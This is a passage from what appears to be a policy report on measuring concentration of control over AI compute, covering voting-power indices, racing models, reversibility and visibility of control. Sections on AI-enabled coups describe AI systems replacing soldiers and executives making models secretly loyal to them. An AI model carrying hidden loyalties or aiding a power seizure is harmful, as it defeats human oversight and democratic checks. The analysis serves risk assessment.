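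The relationships also overlap. Google invests in Anthropic, rents compute to it and competes with it. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents compute to Google as well as to Anthropic. Cen and colleagues separate such ties into types, including supply, investment, ownership and partnership, and allow for loops in which no company is clearly upstream of the others. Their classification records that a tie exists, but measuring control would also require knowing the contract terms. A provider that can end a contract at 30 days' notice has much more power to withhold compute than one that has promised ten years of service. Public documents often leave such clauses out.

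### When several parties decide together

A party's share of the votes in a company can differ from its share of control. If two parties have 51% and 49% of the votes, the HHI of their votes is 5,002. If three parties have 49%, 49% and 2%, it is 4,806, almost the same. Suppose decisions in both companies need more than half of the votes. In the first company, the party with 51% can make every decision alone. In the second, any two parties can outvote the third, so the party with 2% has as much power as each of the others.

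The lawyer John Banzhaf's index of voting power (1965) captures this difference. It lists every group of voters that could win and counts how often each member is critical, meaning that the group would lose without that member. In the company with three parties, the winning groups are AB, AC, BC and ABC. Each party is critical in two of the pairs, and none is critical in ABC, because any two parties have a majority. Each party therefore has a third of the power. In the company with two parties, B is never critical, so A has all the power. The HHI of these power shares is 3,333 for the company with three parties and 10,000 for the company with two.

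The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed another index in 1954. In their model, voters join a coalition one at a time, and the one whose votes complete the majority is pivotal. A voter's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. This index gives the same results as Banzhaf's for these two companies, but not in every case. When three voters hold 50%, 25% and 25% of the votes, the largest has 60% of the power by Banzhaf's index and 67% by Shapley and Shubik's.

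Shares with extra votes are a practical reason to use such an index. Yicai, which published Liu's article, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic planned to give its founders super-voting shares before it listed on the stock market. The headline described these shares and a trust as a double protection against pressure from public shareholders. If a company had 100 shares and its founders held 10 of them with ten votes each, the founders would have 100 votes and the other shareholders, with one vote per share, would have 90. The founders would have 100% of the voting power under majority rule, but their stake would add little to an index of share ownership.

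Voting indices have a serious weakness when the parties have vetoes, because they do not distinguish a party that needs the others' agreement from one that can act alone. If a run can start only with the consent of the developer, the cloud owner and the state, both indices give each party a third of the power to start it. If any one of the three can stop the run, both indices also give each party a third of the power to stop it, even though each can do so without the others.

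In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman suggested measuring these abilities separately, by how often a voter's departure would make a winning group lose and how often a voter's arrival would make a losing group win. Three parties can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and only the group of all three can start the run. Any party could break that group by leaving, so each party's power to prevent a start is 1/1, or 100%. Of the seven groups that can't start the run, only the group of the other two would succeed if a given party joined, so each party's power to bring about a start is 1/7, or 14%. Coleman's two measures correspond closely to withholding and directing power, and they would be more informative here than either of the better-known indices.

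### Concentration inside a company

All the indices so far count each company as one participant. If five developers each carried out a fifth of the world's training, the run-level index would be 2,000, whether thousands of employees had a say in each company's decisions or one chief executive made them all. The index also wouldn't change if a chief executive took control from a board, though this might be the most important change if the concern is that a small group could gain unchecked power.

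Shareholder votes show who can appoint the directors, but many important decisions are made far below that level. It would be possible to count the people who can do each of three things:

- authorise a large training run or restart one that others have stopped;
- reach the model's weights and copy them;
- change the training goals, for example by editing the rules that determine which behaviour the training process rewards.

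A useful measure would record both how many people can access a model's weights and how many of them must act together to copy them. Suppose 500 employees can each copy the weights alone. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of misusing this access in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Reducing the number to 20 lowers the chance to about 2%, but it also concentrates access to the model. Requiring two people to approve each copy reduces the danger from individuals without giving any one person more control.

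The same two numbers determine how many members can block an action. If three members of a committee of five must approve a run, any three can authorise it and any three can prevent it. If all five must approve, any one member can prevent it. For stopping a run, it may be safer to let any one member act alone than to require everyone to agree. OpenAI's emergency procedure assigns several teams to pause suspicious activity, and requiring all of them to agree would make it much slower.

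Formal permissions can also overstate how widely a company has spread control. Five committee members who all depend on the chief executive for their jobs might vote the same way, and a count of permissions would not reveal secret loyalties. Software also complicates the count, because an automated system with permission to launch runs may act for whoever configured it. OpenAI said that its changes in August included reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that a user or program holds all the time instead of requesting them for each task. The company did not publish how many people kept such access or how many could restore it.

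## Whether less concentration is safer

A warning threshold for concentration makes sense only if a lower index is better. That is usually a reasonable assumption when the concern is prices, but it is disputed when the concern is power over AI. People who fear a seizure of power generally want several strong developers, while people who fear a reckless accident often want fewer.

### Why rivals might prevent a seizure of power

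The most detailed argument for dispersal is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

Their argument starts from the fact that a coup needs people to cooperate. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt one, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. AI systems that could fully replace soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle if they obeyed one person. The AI systems might not even have to replace most of the army. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on a theory that soldiers mainly want to end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed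 by convincing everyone that the outcome is already settled. He thinks a coup could succeed with the support of 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing.

The second premise is that a small group could get exclusive access to the best AI systems. Otherwise, replacing people would not be enough, because others could use equally good AI to resist. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to shrink as training costs rise, and perhaps as governments merge projects for security. The first developer to automate AI research might also pull far ahead. It could then protect its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress were much faster, a few months could be an enormous gap.

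If both premises are right, several projects of similar capability can check one another. They can inspect each other's systems, and competition gives each a reason to sell its best models instead of keeping them to itself. Davidson said on AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons for a coup. One reason he gave is that a country has several suppliers, which would all have to collude. Another is that weapons have needed soldiers to operate them, though autonomous weapons would not.

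All of this depends on AI far more capable than today's. Forethought also does not claim that having several projects is enough, since an executive or a head of state might still misuse one of them.

### Sharing what the systems can do

The report's proposals go beyond keeping several developers in business. Because some capabilities are dangerous in anyone's hands, it suggests different rules for each kind:

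- **Strategy and general intellectual work.** Developers should normally offer these to the public. If that is too risky, they should give access to employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.
- **Hacking.** Developers should first share this with the people who secure critical systems, and several parties should monitor its use.
- **AI research.** Employees and auditors need access, so that no small group can build systems that others cannot check.
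- **Weapons development.** Few people should have access, but more than one government body should oversee the work.

The report also recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from several providers, and that these providers use AI from different projects to design those systems. If they all used AI from one project, that project could compromise every provider's products, yet an index of concentration among military suppliers might still be low.

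An index of compute might not capture any of this sharing. The five frontier developers would still score 2,219 for compute use if each gave outsiders full access to its best model. The outsiders would need enough compute to run the model, though.

### Why more developers might be more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

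Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the gain is δse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is δ/n. Teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain and the cost are equal:

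s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If e and μ are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. For an enmity of 0.5, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
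|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

A high μ means differences in skill matter much more than anything a team can gain by cutting safety. More teams usually mean more danger, except when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer.

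Armstrong and colleagues suggest both encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. When no team knows its own or any other team's capabilities, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them, so halving either reduces the risk by the same amount.

Even without a race, more developers mean more chances for one of them to do something reckless. If each of n developers has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three developers and 64% for twenty. The 5% is only an illustration, but the combined chance rises with n for any individual probability between zero and one.

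Governments can also supervise a few developers more closely than many, and a few can more easily agree to slow down. Each developer has to trust that the others are keeping to the agreement, and the number of pairs that must trust each other rises from 3 with three developers to 190 with twenty. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that argues against a single dominant project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

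### How well the arguments hold up

In the racing model, the first team to finish gets everything and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release a series of AI models, and they lose customers over some safety failures before anything catastrophic happens. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. This shows that a developer in a close race can slow down for a few weeks, but it is weak evidence about what a developer would do if waiting meant losing.

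In the model, safety also depends on the gap between the top two teams. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A third team far behind makes no difference. Two evenly matched developers are the most dangerous pair, even though an equal split gives the lowest possible concentration index for two. This complicates the dispersal argument, because rivals must be nearly as capable as the leader to act as a check, which is also when the pressure to cut safety is greatest.

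The 64% figure for twenty developers assumes that their mistakes are independent. If all twenty used the same flawed method, they might fail together or not at all, and the chance of a catastrophe would stay at 5%. For a case in between, suppose there is a 2.5% chance of a shared flaw that causes a catastrophe, and independent mistakes bring each developer's total risk to 5%. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 10% with three developers and 42% with twenty.

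It also assumes that all twenty developers could cause a catastrophe. If only three have systems powerful enough, the risk is 14% however many others there are. If those three merged and the new company carried out all three research programmes with the same care as before, the risk would still be 14%. It would fall only if the company dropped some of the work or took more precautions.

The check that rivals provide is similarly weakened if one government can force them all to comply. Suppose a would-be usurper has two rivals, and each has an independent 20% chance of going along with a seizure of power. The chance that both do is 4%. Now add a 10% chance that a government can force both to comply. The chance that neither resists becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 13.6%, and adding more rivals under the same government could not bring it below 10%. All five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates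 are American, so they share a government.

Having more developers can help a government that wants something most of them would refuse. In its dispute with Anthropic, for example, the Department of War remained free to choose another supplier. If each of five developers had an independent 80% chance of refusing an improper demand, the chance that at least one would accept would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, compared with 20% for a single developer. Several developers are a better check on an abusive government if they can expose or resist what it does with a rival's system than if they can only decline the contract.

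### One national project or several

These arguments come up in the debate about whether the United States should have a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A congressional commission has called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Davidson and Hadshar compare the options in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025).

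They agree that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also limit racing. But competition can improve safety if developers scrutinise each other's systems or if customers want safer products and can recognise them. A single project's effect on racing with China is less clear. Pooling American compute might widen the lead and leave more time for caution. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan.

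The effect on security against theft is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would be a more attractive target, and if it were large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively believe that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any of the developers it replaced, closer ties to the government and less reason to sell its best systems to others. They stress that they are very uncertain, and that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

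Their conclusion depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who put it at 50% and expected a single project to be more careful could accept most of their analysis and still prefer centralisation.

One compromise would be a central project that carries out only the initial, most expensive stage of training and tests the results for safety. It would then have to give several private companies access to its models, which they could adapt and sell. This would limit racing while preserving competition in the use of AI. Forethought objects that a single project could go back on such rules once it was powerful, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues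 that even a benevolent organisation with this much centralised power would do something wrong, because everyone else would live at its mercy. According to the essay, several projects would probably reduce the problem considerably, but three might collude and would still be a lot of centralisation.

Others question whether governments need to centralise AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argues that if AI becomes an input to thousands of different products, a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. Economies of scale may not lead to a single project either. Forethought notes that if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects could split the revenue and each cover its costs.

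In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar was sceptical of the Manhattan Project model and worried about international bodies that would bring all AI development into one institution. She preferred an arrangement like Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, in which a joint body would hire several competing developers. A concentration index for this arrangement would be 10,000 if the joint body counted as the controller of every training run, but could be 2,000 if five developers counted as controlling equal shares.

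### What this means for an index

Very high and very low concentration may both be dangerous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leading developer has a 30% chance of trying to seize power, and each rival independently has a 30% chance of failing to stop it. Each developer also has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risks of a successful seizure and of a catastrophe add up to 35% with one developer, 17% with three and 64% with twenty. Three is the safest number here, and three equal developers have an HHI of 3,333, well above the American threshold of 1,800. But if each rival had a 90% chance of failing to stop a seizure, a single developer would be safest, because each extra rival would raise the risk of a catastrophe by more than it lowered the risk of a seizure.

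The index is also a poor guide to the danger from reckless developers, because it gives little weight to small ones. Four equal developers score 2,500. Three developers with 30% each and twenty with 0.5% each score 2,705, so the two markets look similar. But if even the smallest developers could cause a catastrophe, and each had a 5% chance of doing so, the risk would be 19% in the first market and 69% in the second. The number of developers above some level of capability would be a better measure of this danger than the HHI.

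The best level of concentration probably also differs between parts of the AI industry. In chip supply, lower concentration is mostly better, since more suppliers in more countries would reduce their power to withhold chips and the damage from a stoppage. The main drawback is that governments would find it harder to use a few suppliers to control who gets chips. For compute use by frontier developers, the racing and reckless-actor arguments apply directly, so a moderate number of comparable developers may be safer than one or dozens.

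The two sides of the debate over control of training runs are partly worried about different powers. Those who fear recklessness are concerned with how many parties can start a run alone, and those who fear unchecked power are concerned with whether anyone else can stop it. A policy could therefore limit how many developers can start the largest runs and still let several independent parties stop those runs. A single index of control would not distinguish this arrangement from one in which nobody outside the same few developers could stop a run.

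## How easily control can be undone

A concentration index gives the same score to a share of compute that could disappear next month and to one that nobody could ever take away. Reversibility therefore needs an estimate of its own, which has to answer four questions:

- How long would it take others to undo the control?
- What would it cost them?
- How much of the earlier situation would they get back?
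- Who would still be able to do it?

The table shows how these questions apply to five forms of control, ordered from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Form of control | Time | Cost | What others get back | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental contract | Weeks to about seven years | Cancellation fees and replacement compute | Nearly all the capacity | Either party, a court or a government |
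| Owned chips | Months for a forced sale, three to six years if others wait for the chips to age | Compensation, or rivals' spending on new chips | The capacity, but not what the owner made with it | Governments, and rivals that can buy chips |
| Manufacturing capacity | Four years or more | Billions of dollars for each factory | A second source of chips | A few companies and governments |
| Copied model weights | No end date | No payment can guarantee that every copy is gone | Never the model's secrecy | Nobody completely, though chip owners can limit its use |
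| Entrenched capability lead | Possibly never | Unknown | Perhaps very little | Perhaps nobody outside the ruling group |

### Rented and owned compute

Contracts for large amounts of AI compute often run for years. OpenAI signed a five-year contract with CoreWeave in March 2025 and a seven-year agreement with Amazon that November. If a cloud company ended such a contract early, how quickly the developer recovered would depend on whether another provider had spare capacity. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But if the developer had to wait for a new one-gigawatt data centre, building it would take about 2.1 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

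Replacement compute can also be expensive. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. After a 30% rise, replacing compute that had cost $10 billion a year would cost an extra $3 billion annually. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its successor, which is more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium.

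A long contract makes it harder for a cloud owner to withhold compute, but it also extends the developer's control of the chips. When the contract ends, the developer keeps what it made. If a developer rents a cluster for three months, trains a model and copies the weights elsewhere, the cloud owner can take back every chip without weakening the developer's control of the model.

Owned chips are harder to take away. A government could force a sale, and if the data centre came with the chips, the buyer might be using them within months. Without a forced sale, others have to wait for the chips to age. Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay in use for the largest training runs. It counted from a design's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest of its time. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years, with a range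 of 2.3 to 4.5. These figures slightly overstate the time in use, because developers publish models some time after training them. A company that buys a chip a year after its release also gets a year less of frontier use from it.

Chips stay useful for other work after that, though sources disagree about how long. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. Analysts at Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, think people overstate how fast chips lose their value (Fortune, 2025). They argue that newer software can make a five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first, and that inference often doesn't need the latest hardware. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), is more pessimistic. It argues that resale prices don't support a useful life of five to six years, partly because the companies able to run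 used chips are largely the same ones that want to sell them.

Both views could be right, since a chip with a poor resale price can still run a model. Old chips may therefore lose their value for frontier training well before they stop being useful for running a large AI workforce.

### How growth dilutes a share

An owner's share of the world's compute can fall much faster than its chips age. Suppose a company owns 40% of the world's compute, keeps every chip and stops buying. If the total triples in a year, as it did in 2025, the company's share falls to 40/3, or about 13%, and its contribution to the HHI falls from 1,600 points to 178.

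Growth is now slightly slower. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At the end of 2025 the total stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents, including about 13.3 million added that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 33.3 million and bring the stock to 53.3 million, or 2.7 times the previous total. The same sales growth in 2027 would bring it to about 137 million. The company's 8 million H100-equivalents would be 15% of the stock after one year and 6% after two.

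The dispute about chip lifetimes makes little difference to these shares. With 2.5-fold annual growth, chips from the last two years make up about 84% of the stock even if no chip wears out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips, for much the same reason.

How quickly an unchanged fleet loses its share of capacity depends on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If these rates apply to the whole stock, a fleet that starts the year with 40% on both measures and adds no chips would end it with about 15% of plain compute and 9% of the capacity to run agents.

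Dilution also depends on continued growth. Two trends account for most of the current rate. Hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year and chip performance per dollar by about 49%, which combine to about 2.5-fold growth a year (1.7 × 1.49). If spending levelled off, only chip improvements would keep diluting an idle owner's share, which would eventually take about 21 months to halve instead of nine. Growth in quarterly sales has already slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

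Even rapid dilution weakens withholding power much more than directing power. After two years the company would still have its 8 million H100-equivalents, more than the five frontier developers together were using in December 2025. Switching off those chips would no longer deprive the world of much of its compute, but the company could still train and run everything it could before.

### Factories and copied weights

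Chip makers don't lose their share in this way, because they make the new chips. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales by value at 83% in the first quarter of 2026, after a year in which the world's stock tripled. A share like this falls only if buyers switch to other suppliers, which may first have to build factories.

TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. A newcomer would also have to learn how to make the chips, which TSMC already knew. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year over the same length of time, it would become about 60 times as large. A buyer that started with 10% of the stock and could get no new chips would end with less than 0.2%. A new factory would come far too late for this buyer, which would need another existing supplier or a government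 that could order the original supplier to sell.

Once a model's weights have been stolen, nobody can confirm that every copy is gone. A thief can keep a copy despite a court order to delete it, and catching the thief doesn't solve the problem if someone else already has the file. Others can still control the hardware that a thief would need to run the model.

This report ranks copied weights as harder to undo than a monopoly in manufacturing because a model that can help with a serious attack remains dangerous after better ones appear. However, a copied model does lose its edge quickly at today's rate of progress. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. In hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months in October. Someone who stole a frontier model might therefore have only a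 few months before anyone could download something similar, which is a reason to rank copied weights as easier to undo.

### A lead that feeds itself

Dilution works only on a holder that grows more slowly than everyone else. If a holder with share s multiplies its compute by h in a year, and the others together multiply theirs by r, its new share is

sh / (sh + (1 − s)r).

A company that stops buying has an h of 1. If a company started with 40% of compute and quadrupled its holdings each year (h = 4) while everyone else's grew 2.5-fold (r = 2.5), its share would be 52% after one year, 63% after two and 73% after three. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute spending growth at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold, well above the 70% growth in hyperscalers' capital spending.

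Fast growth makes a lead self-reinforcing only if the lead itself produces the growth, for example because the best models earn the most money, which then buys the most chips. A developer might pull ahead with a shrinking share of the hardware if automated AI research improved its methods fast enough. For example, the company whose share of the world's chips fell from 40% to 13% would still have 40% of the world's effective compute if its methods got 4.3 times as much out of each chip as everyone else's.

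No developer appears to have such a lead now. The short gap between open and closed models is evidence against one, although outsiders can compare only the models they can test. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI notes that sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held it.

A capability lead becomes hardest to undo when it also brings political power. Besides making rulers less dependent on other people, AI could, as Stead and Hobbs describe, weaken other ways of ending an entrenched order:

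- Rival countries or companies can overtake the leader, unless the lead keeps growing.
- Leaders die and societies change their values, while values built into AI systems could persist.
- A society can turn to alternatives, provided it hasn't become dependent on one set of AI systems.

Forethought adds that new rulers could perhaps use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Even removing a ruler might not end his control. A chief executive could order AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Whoever took over would have to find and remove the hidden loyalty, possibly with the help of AI systems that shared it.

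The process could start long before any coup. Akimitsu cites the economist Zingales, who argued in 2017 that market power gives a company the means and the motive to acquire political power, which then protects its market power. He also cites Acemoglu and Robinson, whose 2008 model shows how elites can invest in informal power to weaken the effect of new formal institutions. A company whose share of compute would otherwise fall within a year might spend that year lobbying for export rules or licences that keep its rivals from buying chips.

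### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a standard argument for taking more care with irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the future benefits of preserving it were uncertain. Because people can develop the land later but can't restore the wilderness afterwards, preserving it has extra value if they expect to learn more, even if they are indifferent to risk. This extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

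In the case of compute, letting a company gain control corresponds to developing the land, and preventing it corresponds to preservation. Suppose that acting now to prevent the control costs 10, in whatever unit one uses for harm. If the company later abuses its control and others can correct the abuse, the harm is 30. With a probability p of abuse, doing nothing costs 30p on average, so acting pays when

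30p > 10, or p > 33%.

If nobody can correct the abuse, the harm is 200, and acting pays when

200p > 10, or p > 5%.

At a 10% chance of abuse, the expected loss from doing nothing is 3 in the first case and 20 in the second. It makes sense to wait in the first case and act in the second, even though the company is equally likely to misbehave in both.

So far the lower threshold comes only from the greater harm. Learning lowers it further. Suppose the restriction costs 4 in its first year and 6 afterwards, and that after a year the regulator will know whether the company would abuse its control. If the company turns out to be harmless, the regulator can lift the restriction and save the 6. The expected cost of acting is then 4 + 6p, and acting pays when

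200p > 4 + 6p, or p > 2.1%.

At a 10% chance of abuse, the restriction would cost 4.6 on average instead of 10. The difference of 5.4 is the quasi-option value.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the decision. This is only partly true of AI. Researchers will learn more about what AI systems can do whoever owns the chips, but they may learn how a particular company behaves with a great deal of compute only after it has that compute. If a year of restriction taught the regulator nothing, the expected cost would return to 10 and the threshold to 5%. Letting the company have a smaller amount of compute and watching what it did might then be better than a complete ban.

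The threshold also depends heavily on the estimate of 200 for the harm. Someone who put the harm at 2,000 would act at a 0.5% chance of abuse. Anyone who imagined a bad enough outcome could justify almost any intervention.

### When the remedy is irreversible too

The main objection to the argument is that the remedy may also be impossible to undo. The OECD illustrates the general point with single-use investments, such as fishing fleets. A government that subsidises a chip factory to break a monopoly can't get all its money back if the monopoly turns out to be harmless. That loss is limited, but the loss may not be limited when a state takes over compute to prevent a private company from dominating it, because the takeover would put the chips under the control of an organisation that already has an army and a police force.

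Suppose the state abuses its new control with probability q, and nobody can correct that abuse either. Acting now costs 10 + 200q on average. If the private abuse would also be irreversible, acting pays when

200p > 10 + 200q, or p > 5% + q.

In other words, the company's probability of abusing its control must exceed the state's by more than five percentage points. If others could correct the company's abuse, the condition becomes 30p > 10 + 200q, which is much harder to meet.

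| Chance that the state abuses its control | Threshold if others can correct the company's abuse | Threshold if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 5% |
| 2% | 47% | 7% |
| 4% | 60% | 9% |
| 10% | 100% | 15% |

Even if a private abuse were certain, a takeover with a 10% chance of state abuse would at best break even if others could correct the private abuse. The table also assumes that the takeover removes the private danger completely. If it removed only half the danger, the threshold for an irreversible private abuse would be 10% + 2q, or 18% when q is 4%.

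By the same sums, a state takeover is less risky if others can end it. If a legislature or a court could correct the state's abuse, so that it did 30 units of harm instead of 200, a 10% chance of it would add only 3 to the expected harm from acting. The takeover would then be worthwhile if the chance of an irreversible private abuse exceeded 6.5%, instead of 15%. States sometimes give back what they have taken. The US government took control of the country's railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920. But an expiry date in the law helps only if someone can still enforce it. The US government of that time needed railway workers, taxpayers and a cooperative Congress, while a government with enough loyal AI systems might need none of them.

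In its report, Forethought advises governments to protect any central AI project against coups. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while trying to seize power. It expects some safeguards, such as terms of service that the developer enforces technically, to be harder to remove because no one person can cancel them.

Publishing a model's weights is another irreversible remedy, though it works in the opposite direction. It would end a developer's exclusive control of the model within hours. If the model then turned out to help people make weapons, nobody could withdraw it.

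A temporary limit on purchases would be much easier to reverse, because the regulator could lift it at any time. If a regulator stopped the company with 40% of the world's compute from buying or renting more, growth elsewhere at the current rate would reduce its share to about 15% in a year. The company would keep all its existing chips and models, so the limit would do little against a developer that already had enough compute to improve its own systems faster than its rivals.

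## What outsiders can see

Nobody can undo a form of control without knowing it exists. Visibility means how soon and how reliably outsiders can detect a form of control and estimate its size. The table orders six forms from easiest to hardest to see. The order is a judgement and depends on who is looking, since a regulator with legal powers can see more than a journalist.

| Form of control | Main evidence | Who holds the evidence | How late it arrives |
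|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Company accounts, customs records | Chip makers and buyers, though totals are public | Up to a few months |
| Data centres | Satellite images, local permits | Mostly public | Often before the site opens |
| Cloud contracts | Billing records, announcements, investor documents | The two companies | Months, and some terms never come out |
| Training runs | Training logs, cloud records | The developer and any cloud company it rents from | After the model's release, if at all |
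| Internal use of models | Usage logs, staff | The developer | Months or never |
| Secret loyalties | Training data, code, the model's behaviour | Perhaps a handful of people | Perhaps only when the model acts |

Outsiders often learn about a data centre before they learn who bought its chips. Chip sales still rank above data centres in the table because sales figures cover most of the world's stock of chips, while researchers have located only about half of it. The forms that reveal directing power, from training runs to secret loyalties, are all in the lower half of the table.

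### Chip sales

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, but it describes groups of customers and rarely names buyers. The groups can also change. In mid-2025 Nvidia said that large cloud companies made up about half of its data centre revenue, and in January 2026 it said that hyperscalers made up slightly over half. Epoch AI takes only the later figure to include Meta. On that reading, adding Meta to the earlier figure raises it to about 60%, so the hyperscalers' share fell between the two statements.

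Sales figures also don't show where a chip ends up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. It combines two calculations, one from each end of the trade. The first draws on indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate channels or went missing. The second draws on reporting about how many sellers there are in the Chinese grey market and how much they sell. The two calculations should agree, since every smuggled chip has to appear at both ends. Their medians are 530,000 and 700,000.

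Most of the uncertainty is about undetected cases. If the alleged 300,000 were 80% of the true total, the total would be 375,000. If they were 10%, it would be 3 million, before subtracting any false allegations. Epoch AI's central assumption, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of the smuggled compute is detected.

The evidence can also arrive late. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but the analysis appeared at least eight months after the shipments.

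### Data centres and their tenants

A large AI data centre is easy to see because it usually has a substation, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment outside the buildings. Epoch AI looks for these in satellite images. Local permits often list the number and power of the generators.

Cooling equipment also indicates a site's size, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. An industry rule of thumb is that every 3 gallons a minute remove about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, which implies a capacity of 212 megawatts.

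Most estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for a site's computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site that it puts at 100,000 H100-equivalents might therefore have between 71,000 and 140,000. The error could be larger if Epoch AI has inferred the wrong type of chip.

Coverage of the world's AI compute has improved quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its dataset captured 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. Epoch AI launched a database that November covering about 15% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its coverage at 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, but its 90% interval ran from 30% to 79%. Sales figures show that the other chips exist but don't give their locations.

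Even a complete map would not show who uses each site. Cloud companies and developers often keep their arrangements secret, so outsiders rely on announcements, leaks and documents for investors. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai revealed their spending on compute for research and development when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For OpenAI, Epoch AI has had to use spending projections from the press, and it calls the resulting estimates "quite uncertain".

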